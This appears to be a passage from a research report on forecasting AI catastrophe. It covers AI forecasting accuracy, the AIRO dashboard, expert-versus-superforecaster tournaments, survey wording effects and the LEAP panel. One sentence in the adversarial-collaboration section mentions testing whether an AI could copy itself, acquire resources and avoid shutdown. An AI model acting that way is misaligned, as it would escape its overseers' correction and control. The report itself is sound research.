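| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

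Only the two harmful instructions at the bottom had statistically significant effects in the main analysis. In a simpler analysis, the two instructions about past frequencies and one asking the model to step back from the question helped a little. The benefit of using past frequencies fits the human results, in which comparison classes were the part of the training most closely linked to accuracy. Combining the best instructions in a second experiment did not reliably improve the forecasts, and a long set of instructions written by superforecasters made them worse.

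The models showed almost no overconfidence for the warning to correct. Their forecasts were on average 13.4 points from 50% with no special instructions and 13.7 points with the warning. Their Brier scores of around 0.21 were only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Asking for Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts more confident, at 19.9 points from 50%, but less accurate. These models are two years old, and newer ones may respond differently. But the experiment shows that organisers can't assume an instruction that helps people will help a language model.

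### How accurate AI forecasters have become

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best human forecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) still found superforecasters ahead on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasts. By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

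Contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where people and AI systems answer the same questions, show the same trend. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. A year earlier the margin had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, so adding many weaker forecasters made the average worse. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places partway through another Metaculus contest. De Neufville works with a company that makes an AI forecasting system.

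The ForecastBench result is open to reasonable objections. The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so comparing them with newer systems requires a statistical adjustment, which the institute concedes grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same complaint more forcefully, though the firm sells human forecasts. On market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, so they could do well by staying close to it. Dominus (2026), a forum writer, calculates that no entrant, human or AI, reliably beat that price. But the Metaculus results, which don't depend on the 2024 baseline, also put the best AI systems roughly level with the professionals.

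We can't tell from these contests how well AI systems forecast catastrophes. Many ForecastBench questions are about whether a published series, such as an interest rate, will rise within days or weeks. AI systems are especially good at these because they can quickly look up past data. There are no past data on AI catastrophes, and no well-informed market price to start from.

Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, are also harder. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander (2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*) that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is testing this with a strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see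 what difference it makes, which they can't do in the real world. Risk models consist largely of conditional questions, including every step in SaferAI's chains and every premise after Carlsmith's first.

### AIRO

The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless launched a dashboard of AI-generated forecasts of catastrophe in September 2026. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the dashboard as a supplement to human forecasts. Every week, four leading models research each question on the web and submit a probability with a short explanation, and the dashboard reports the median probability. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, all from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

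The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results, along with a human expert panel's answers to similar questions from a few months earlier. The table shows the probability of an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Question | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
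| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The four models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), a fivefold difference. The dashboard's median was three times the human figure. Neither gap shows which estimate is right. The models' estimates also aren't fully independent of human ones, because the models can find published expert estimates in their web searches. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the systems estimating the risk are of the same kind as the systems being assessed.

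AIRO also asks conditional questions. When each model assumed that AI capabilities would advance faster over the next six months than it expected (the 75th percentile of its own forecast), its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would turn 0.47% into about 0.67%. That factor depends on the kind of forecast at which AI systems have been weakest, and on forecasts of AI progress, which both people and AI systems have often set too low. It also doesn't measure the risk that faster progress would add, since whatever speeds up progress, such as looser rules, might itself be dangerous.

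Outcomes will do little to validate the forecasts for the next few years, because the probabilities are too small to check against a handful of results. By the surgeons' rule of thumb, it would take about 30,000 independent questions to show that AIRO's 0.01% for the next 12 months was too high. The dashboard also covers smaller harms, such as cyber incidents, and some of those questions may resolve soon enough to show whether the models' probabilities are too high or too low. But a good score on those questions would not show that the same models can judge events that have never happened.

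## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Unlike the AI systems behind AIRO, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to defend their estimates to people who disagreed. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, how likely human extinction and other disasters were, and paid them to persuade one another. The superforecasters had a record of accuracy, but mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within a year or two. The experts knew AI, biology or nuclear weapons but had no such record.

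### Stages and payments

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the tournament's design in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups, and in the fourth each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words.

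All participants answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

The organisers set aside money for bonuses on the short-run questions, to be paid in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. They also gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful. Neither payment gives participants a reason to think hard about 2100, and few people would work for a $10 bonus that arrives in 78 years.

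The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Each person gave their own estimate and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, but could earn money only for the two predictions. The idea is that someone who expects a group to weigh the evidence carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same. This works only if the group's answers are well considered. Karger gives the contrasting example of predicting a random person in New York City, who might shrug and answer 50% to a hard question.

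In the earlier test of this method, with 1,500 members of the public, people paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right. Both groups were more accurate than people who earned nothing for accuracy.

Experts and superforecasters in the tournament were known to disagree. An AI expert who believes the risk is 3% but expects superforecasters to say 0.4% earns the most by entering 0.4% as her prediction of their forecast. That rewards her for understanding the other side, which is worth measuring, but not for improving her own estimate. The headline figures come from participants' own estimates, which carried no reward.

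Participants who best predicted other participants' answers also gave lower estimates of every risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so the result may not mean that better forecasters worry less.

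### The estimates

The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities for 2100. For a single cause, "experts" means specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
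| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

If experts simply exaggerated small probabilities, they should have exaggerated the one in the last row too. The groups agreed on that risk, for which there is a long record to consult, since asteroid impacts have left traces over millions of years. They disagreed about risks where each person had to decide what counted as evidence.

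Superforecasters and experts differed more about the consequences of AI than about its progress. The median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. Superforecasters tended to expect that regulation, caution or technical obstacles would prevent a capable system from causing a disaster.

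Participants who thought one risk was high also tended to think the others were. This may be because some participants are gloomier than others, or because they share a reasonable belief, for example that AI will make engineered pandemics easier to cause. Karger sees no way to tell these explanations apart with the tournament's data.

### Four months of debate

Before any discussion, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The superforecasters had also lowered their estimate, moving away from the experts.

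Even the halving is hard to attribute to persuasion. The change is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are independent, and the forecasters had been reading one another's arguments for months. Karger also suspects that news of growing attention to AI safety reassured some experts. In a comment under the institute's announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left first, the median would fall without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their forecasts much, but he accepts that the dropouts make any change between the first and last stages hard to interpret.

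Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence and revising their probabilities by Bayes' theorem. They argue that it is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when no outcome could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

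The evidence also fits a more charitable explanation. Someone who believes AI progress is exponential should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and startling ones for the next fifty. Karger says in the interview that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. Overestimating how many people share one's view is a clearer error, but someone can make it and still be right about AI. The two findings also concern only the worried side, so they can't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their minds.

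Some exchanges were unlikely to persuade anyone. Karger recalls experts citing the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates of existential risk, and superforecasters replying that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. In other threads, participants changed their forecasts after a teammate pointed out a fact they had missed.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Experts on their own subjects and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below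 the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

The groups were equally accurate overall, but their forecasts included large errors in both directions. All of them underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on three standard tests of AI systems and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
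|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate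 on AI but less accurate on climate.

The AI results should move an undecided reader only a little towards the experts on the speed of AI progress, and they don't settle which group understands AI better. The experts gave each of the four outcomes about 2 to 4 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes weren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this pushed up all four. The combined evidence is therefore closer to a single ratio of 2 to 4 than to the odds of about 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give.

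Individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to many questions being about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. Combining forecasts would have produced much of this gain even if teammates had never talked to each other. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

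Accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of the various risks by 2100, so the scores didn't show whose long-run estimates to trust, although the organisers had hoped they would. Karger had predicted an unclear result a year earlier, because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had given similar short-run forecasts. If two people agree about 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100. The accuracy scores were also noisy, because the questions were few and many were related, and that noise would hide any weak correlation.

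The superforecasters' estimate also depends on how fast AI advances. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. When they assumed that AI able to do all human work cheaply would exist by 2070, they put it at 1%. The same assumption raised the experts' estimate from 2% to 6%. For a reader who now thinks such AI is nearly certain to arrive by 2070, the relevant superforecaster estimate is therefore about 1%, not the tournament's 0.38%.

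The superforecasters' figures are also hard to reconcile. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060. A 50% chance of AI by then and a 1% risk if it arrives would imply a total risk of at least 0.5%, more than twice their unconditional estimate. The questions defined AI differently, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent when multiplied, but the mismatch suggests that some superforecasters did not use their own forecasts of AI progress when estimating risk.

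### A second attempt with 22 people

An obvious explanation for the stalemate is that the participants barely argued. One participant, commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that only about a third of the team took part in the discussion and that it was hardly better than ordinary internet talk. Another described repeatedly rewording the same scepticism to fit slightly different questions. In comments on the institute's announcement, a participant recalled forgetting the details while waiting more than a week for replies, and spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

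The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

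The question was now whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants met in pairs on video calls, most of which had a moderator, and had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes.

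A crux was a question whose answer ought to change someone's estimate for 2100, and it would usually resolve by 2030. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers turned the best ideas into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Four of the questions went on to a second round, where participants spent about an hour on each. For every question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

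These numbers show how informative a question is to a particular person. For example, someone might put the risk at 25% and think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25%, as they must if she is consistent. By the researchers' measure, a question like this is 5 to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will occur. At least half the people in each group had a question this informative.

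Questions that would bring the two groups together were much weaker. The best was whether METR, whose time-horizon measurements appeared in the *AI 2027* model, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

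The sceptics' forecasts account for much of this. They gave such a finding only about a 1% chance by 2030, and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose, using invented figures, that their opponent would move from 25% to 28% if the finding occurred and to 22% if it didn't. The gap between them would shrink from 24.9 percentage points to 21.9 without the finding but widen to 27 with it, even though the sceptic's estimate would have risen tenfold.

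The participants considered each crux separately, so several surprises in the same direction might change their views more than any one would. They may also be wrong about how they would react. Karger knows of no good data on whether people can forecast their own changes of mind.

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had started to respond to AI, which was news rather than something a sceptic had told them.

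Since each group could summarise the other's arguments well, Rosenberg and colleagues count the project as moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the groups' disagreement. That seems fair, but the researchers chose the sceptics partly for their low estimates, so the result shows that long discussion rarely converts committed sceptics. A typical superforecaster, with no position to defend, might have been easier to persuade.

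### Where the two camps part

Despite their different headline numbers, both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow: the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, distrusted arguments with many logical steps, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The concerned group based its reasoning on what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

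The two groups' estimates were closer over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the dispute is largely about timing. Part of the agreement may be due to how the question was asked. The set included outcomes milder than extinction, such as a steep fall in human well-being, and participants gave a separate probability for each outcome. Tversky and Koehler's work predicts that listing outcomes separately will raise the total, and a sceptic's total has more room to rise.

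The gap stayed wide when the researchers changed the outcome. The median probability that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. So the two groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

### Who the experts were

Karger calls the tournament's experts a convenience sample. About 500 people applied, some after hearing of it through the organisers' professional networks, and research assistants then judged who counted as an expert. Readers of the institute's announcement noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement. One reader added that an expert willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas, which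 could raise the estimates.

Karger replies that the experts' figures resemble those in earlier surveys. This is only partly reassuring, because worried people may also have been keener to answer those surveys. He adds that selection affected the superforecasters too. Three told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting, so those who did join may have been more worried than the rest. Some participants also doubted whether everyone labeled a superforecaster was one. One wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they had apparently been counted as a superforecaster by mistake. A few such cases would hardly shift the group's median, and nobody has shown that there were many.

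None of this shows which estimate is too high. Karger stresses that the true risk might lie outside the range of both groups' estimates, since nobody knows how well people forecast very small probabilities. A survey of the public run alongside the tournament suggested that the figures may also depend heavily on how the organisers asked for them.

### Using the disagreement

For a decision maker, the two medians are best used to test whether the disagreement affects a decision. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. That would cut the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points using the experts' median, and by 0.038 using the superforecasters'. If the programme is worth its cost at both figures, the disagreement doesn't matter. If it is worth it only at the higher one, the decision depends on a question that four months of debate didn't settle. Karger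 recommends using the medians this way, and mentions a study by the economist Matt Clancy on whether faster science is good for the world, in which the answer depended on which group Clancy believed.

The groups agreed more about which risks to prioritise than about how likely those risks were. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the follow-up saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. Open Philanthropy, which bases some of its grants on views about AI risk, found the tournament report useful as a challenge to those views and awarded the institute $75,000 for it.

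The tournament can't show whether taking part improved anyone's judgment. The organisers had no comparison group that forecast over the same months without debating, and they received too few first-round answers to the short-run questions to compare accuracy before and after the discussions. Karger has since concluded that he should have asked fewer questions and structured the arguments more. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute surveyed 100 experts instead of keeping them together for months.

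More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer will add to the evidence on how fast AI arrived, but the two groups disagree mainly about what happens afterwards.

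## How survey design changes estimates of AI risk

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of how likely various events are, then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million.

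| Extinction by 2100 | Percentage | "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate of the risk from AI was 600,000 times lower when people filled in the X in "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events than when they gave a percentage. The examples included a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president. People who filled in the X typically put the chance of human extinction this century below 1 in 10 million, while those who gave a percentage typically put it just under 1 in 16.

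The institute changed both the scale and the list of examples, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. People mostly see percentages between about 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and see odds in lotteries, so someone who means "possible but very unlikely" might write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other. The examples gave people very small numbers to start from, as in the anchoring studies.

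Two more groups would have separated the effect of the examples from the effect of the answer scale. One would have seen the same examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and answered with a percentage, and the other would have filled in the X without any examples. If only the people who saw examples had given tiny answers, the scale would not have been the cause. A version with more common events, such as rolling a five with a fair die, could have tested whether the choice of examples mattered.

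The size of the AI risk relative to the risk from all causes hardly changed between the two forms. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes on the percentage form and 50% on the odds form. A decision maker who only wants to rank risks could use either form, but anyone who multiplies the probability by the number of lives at stake would get very different answers from the two forms.

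The institute did not give the odds form to the tournament's experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The tournament gives this some indirect support, since both groups gave very small numbers when answering in percentages, putting extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%. But even a much weaker effect would matter. A thousandfold reduction would lower the superforecasters' estimate for AI from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. The employee also said that researchers had studied low-probability forecasts very little and that the institute had started a project on them.

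### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much wording affects specialists' answers too. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the research group's *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 waves. The 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents, all with recent papers at leading AI venues. Its forecast dates are now of historical interest, but it is still useful evidence about wording because the researchers gave different versions of many questions to randomly chosen groups.

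Some respondents answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them named the years by which they thought this had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Other respondents answered similar questions about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

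| Question in 2023 | Time until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents name the year | 17 years |
| All tasks, respondents give the probability | 34 years |
| All tasks, both versions combined | 24 years (2047) |
| All occupations, both versions combined | 93 years (2116) |

Respondents asked to name a year gave forecasts half as far in the future as those asked for a probability, and the same pattern had appeared in 2016 and 2022. Perhaps asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% suggests that such a year exists, whereas asking for probabilities only up to 50 years ahead lets doubters answer 30% without saying when, if ever, the chance would reach 90%.

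The gap between tasks and occupations is larger and harder to explain. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Yet in all three waves that Grace and colleagues compare, researchers expected all occupations to be automated more than 60 years after machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people also estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest case could have made the whole process seem slower, and the respondents asked about tasks had no similar prompt.

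The date of 2116 also depends partly on the analysis. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. People who gave probabilities were usually asked about no more than 50 years ahead, so their forecasts for 93 years ahead are extrapolated from the shape of the fitted curve.

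Answers to the extinction questions varied less. Each respondent received one of three versions. The first was about future AI progress wiping out humanity or permanently and severely disempowering people. The second was about the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control AI. Since that is only one way AI could cause the outcome, the second version should have received a lower probability, but its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first.

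The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% between the first and second versions, but the share of people who gave 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%. Because people favour round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% when that share crosses half. A difference of four percentage points between groups of 1,321 and 661 could easily be chance.

The choice between median and mean matters more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the first version. Both correctly summarize the same answers, but a minority of very worried researchers pulls up the mean.

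Grace and colleagues also asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was lower, at 9%. Assuming that such AI exists should, if anything, make extinction more likely. Having to leave room for four other outcomes probably lowered the highest answers. The tournament's forecasters also had to divide 100% among all the possible answers.

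Critics also object to who took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. About 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely to respond and found that most responded at similar rates. This eases concern about bias by career stage or region, but not by level of worry about AI, because nobody knows how worried the people who declined were. Sarma and colleagues mention that researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential may instead be overrepresented. AI Impacts argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its method.

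Surveying different people can change the answer far more than any wording in the survey did. Before an event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the first extinction question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried already, though the researchers had also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

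### A panel that asks every month

A survey carried out every year or two is hard to score, because most of its questions are about distant dates and its respondents change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey meant to fix this. The panel, known as LEAP, began in June 2025 with 339 experts, whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose partly because policymakers would take notice of them. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute plans to continue the surveys until 2028.

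For most quantities, panelists give three forecasts. The median expert's middle forecast was that AI would assist 18% of US working hours in 2030, and the median lower forecast was 9%. A panelist who gives 9% as the lower forecast thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the result will be below it. This format lets the researchers separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. The two contribute about equally to the spread of forecasts.

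Careful design didn't prevent a mistake in reporting. In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average estimates were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The first version of the report, published in November 2025, presented these expected shares of the panel as probabilities, so it described experts as seeing a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

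A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Three invented panelists could all answer 23% while holding very different beliefs:

| Panelist's belief about the vote in 2030 | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 23% will certainly choose rapid and 49% moderate | 23% | 0% |
| 23% chance that everyone chooses rapid, otherwise nobody does | 23% | 23% |
| 40% chance that 58% choose rapid, otherwise nobody does | 23% | 40% |

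The institute asked the question indirectly so that it could score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "rapid", but the panel's own vote will determine the answer used for scoring. Reciprocal scoring in the tournament relied on the same idea. The drawback is that the answers describe what panelists expect other panelists to say.

After titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, and others complained on an online forum, the institute corrected the report within about three weeks. The new wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that progress was rapid. Another complaint was that even the slow scenario was demanding, because it included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours. Anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow", which makes the 28% hard to interpret.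 One of the report's writers replied that some panelists thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

A later question still depends on a panel's vote, but it avoids the confusion by asking for a probability. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median estimate was 80%. Among experts who assumed this would happen, the median date was 2050.

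### How the forecasts have fared

AI progress has already outpaced several of LEAP's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with results up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's own.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
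| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | 10% (experts) | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but formal validation is still to come |

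FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems, each of which could take a doctoral student several days. The public's median forecast for AI's score in 2030 was 50%, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. AI passed that level more than four years early. The forecast about software tasks came from a survey that was still open when the new result appeared, so AI had nearly eight months of 2026 left to beat it.

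The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, of which mathematicians had solved one in 25 years. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave such an event a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the question resolves as "yes", the 10% forecast for 2027 will have a squared error of 0.81.

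Many panelists with low forecasts based their arguments on the past rate of solutions. A constant rate of one solution every 25 years implies a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027 and a 19% chance by the end of 2030, almost exactly the median forecasts. In the earlier forecasting tournament, starting from the frequency of similar events was the habit most closely linked to accuracy. Here it seems to have misled people, because the past rate came from mathematicians working without capable AI. Forecasters with higher estimates mostly ignored the rate and cited recent progress, including a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

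The question's wording also makes the score harder to interpret. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many people with low forecasts thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet. Their forecasts may therefore reflect their views on the award procedure as well as on AI. Panelists also disagreed about what "substantially assist" meant. Separating the proof from the prize in the question would have avoided both problems.

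The latest wave of the AI Impacts survey did worse on a similar question. Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. If the September solution holds up, that estimate was about 28 years too late.

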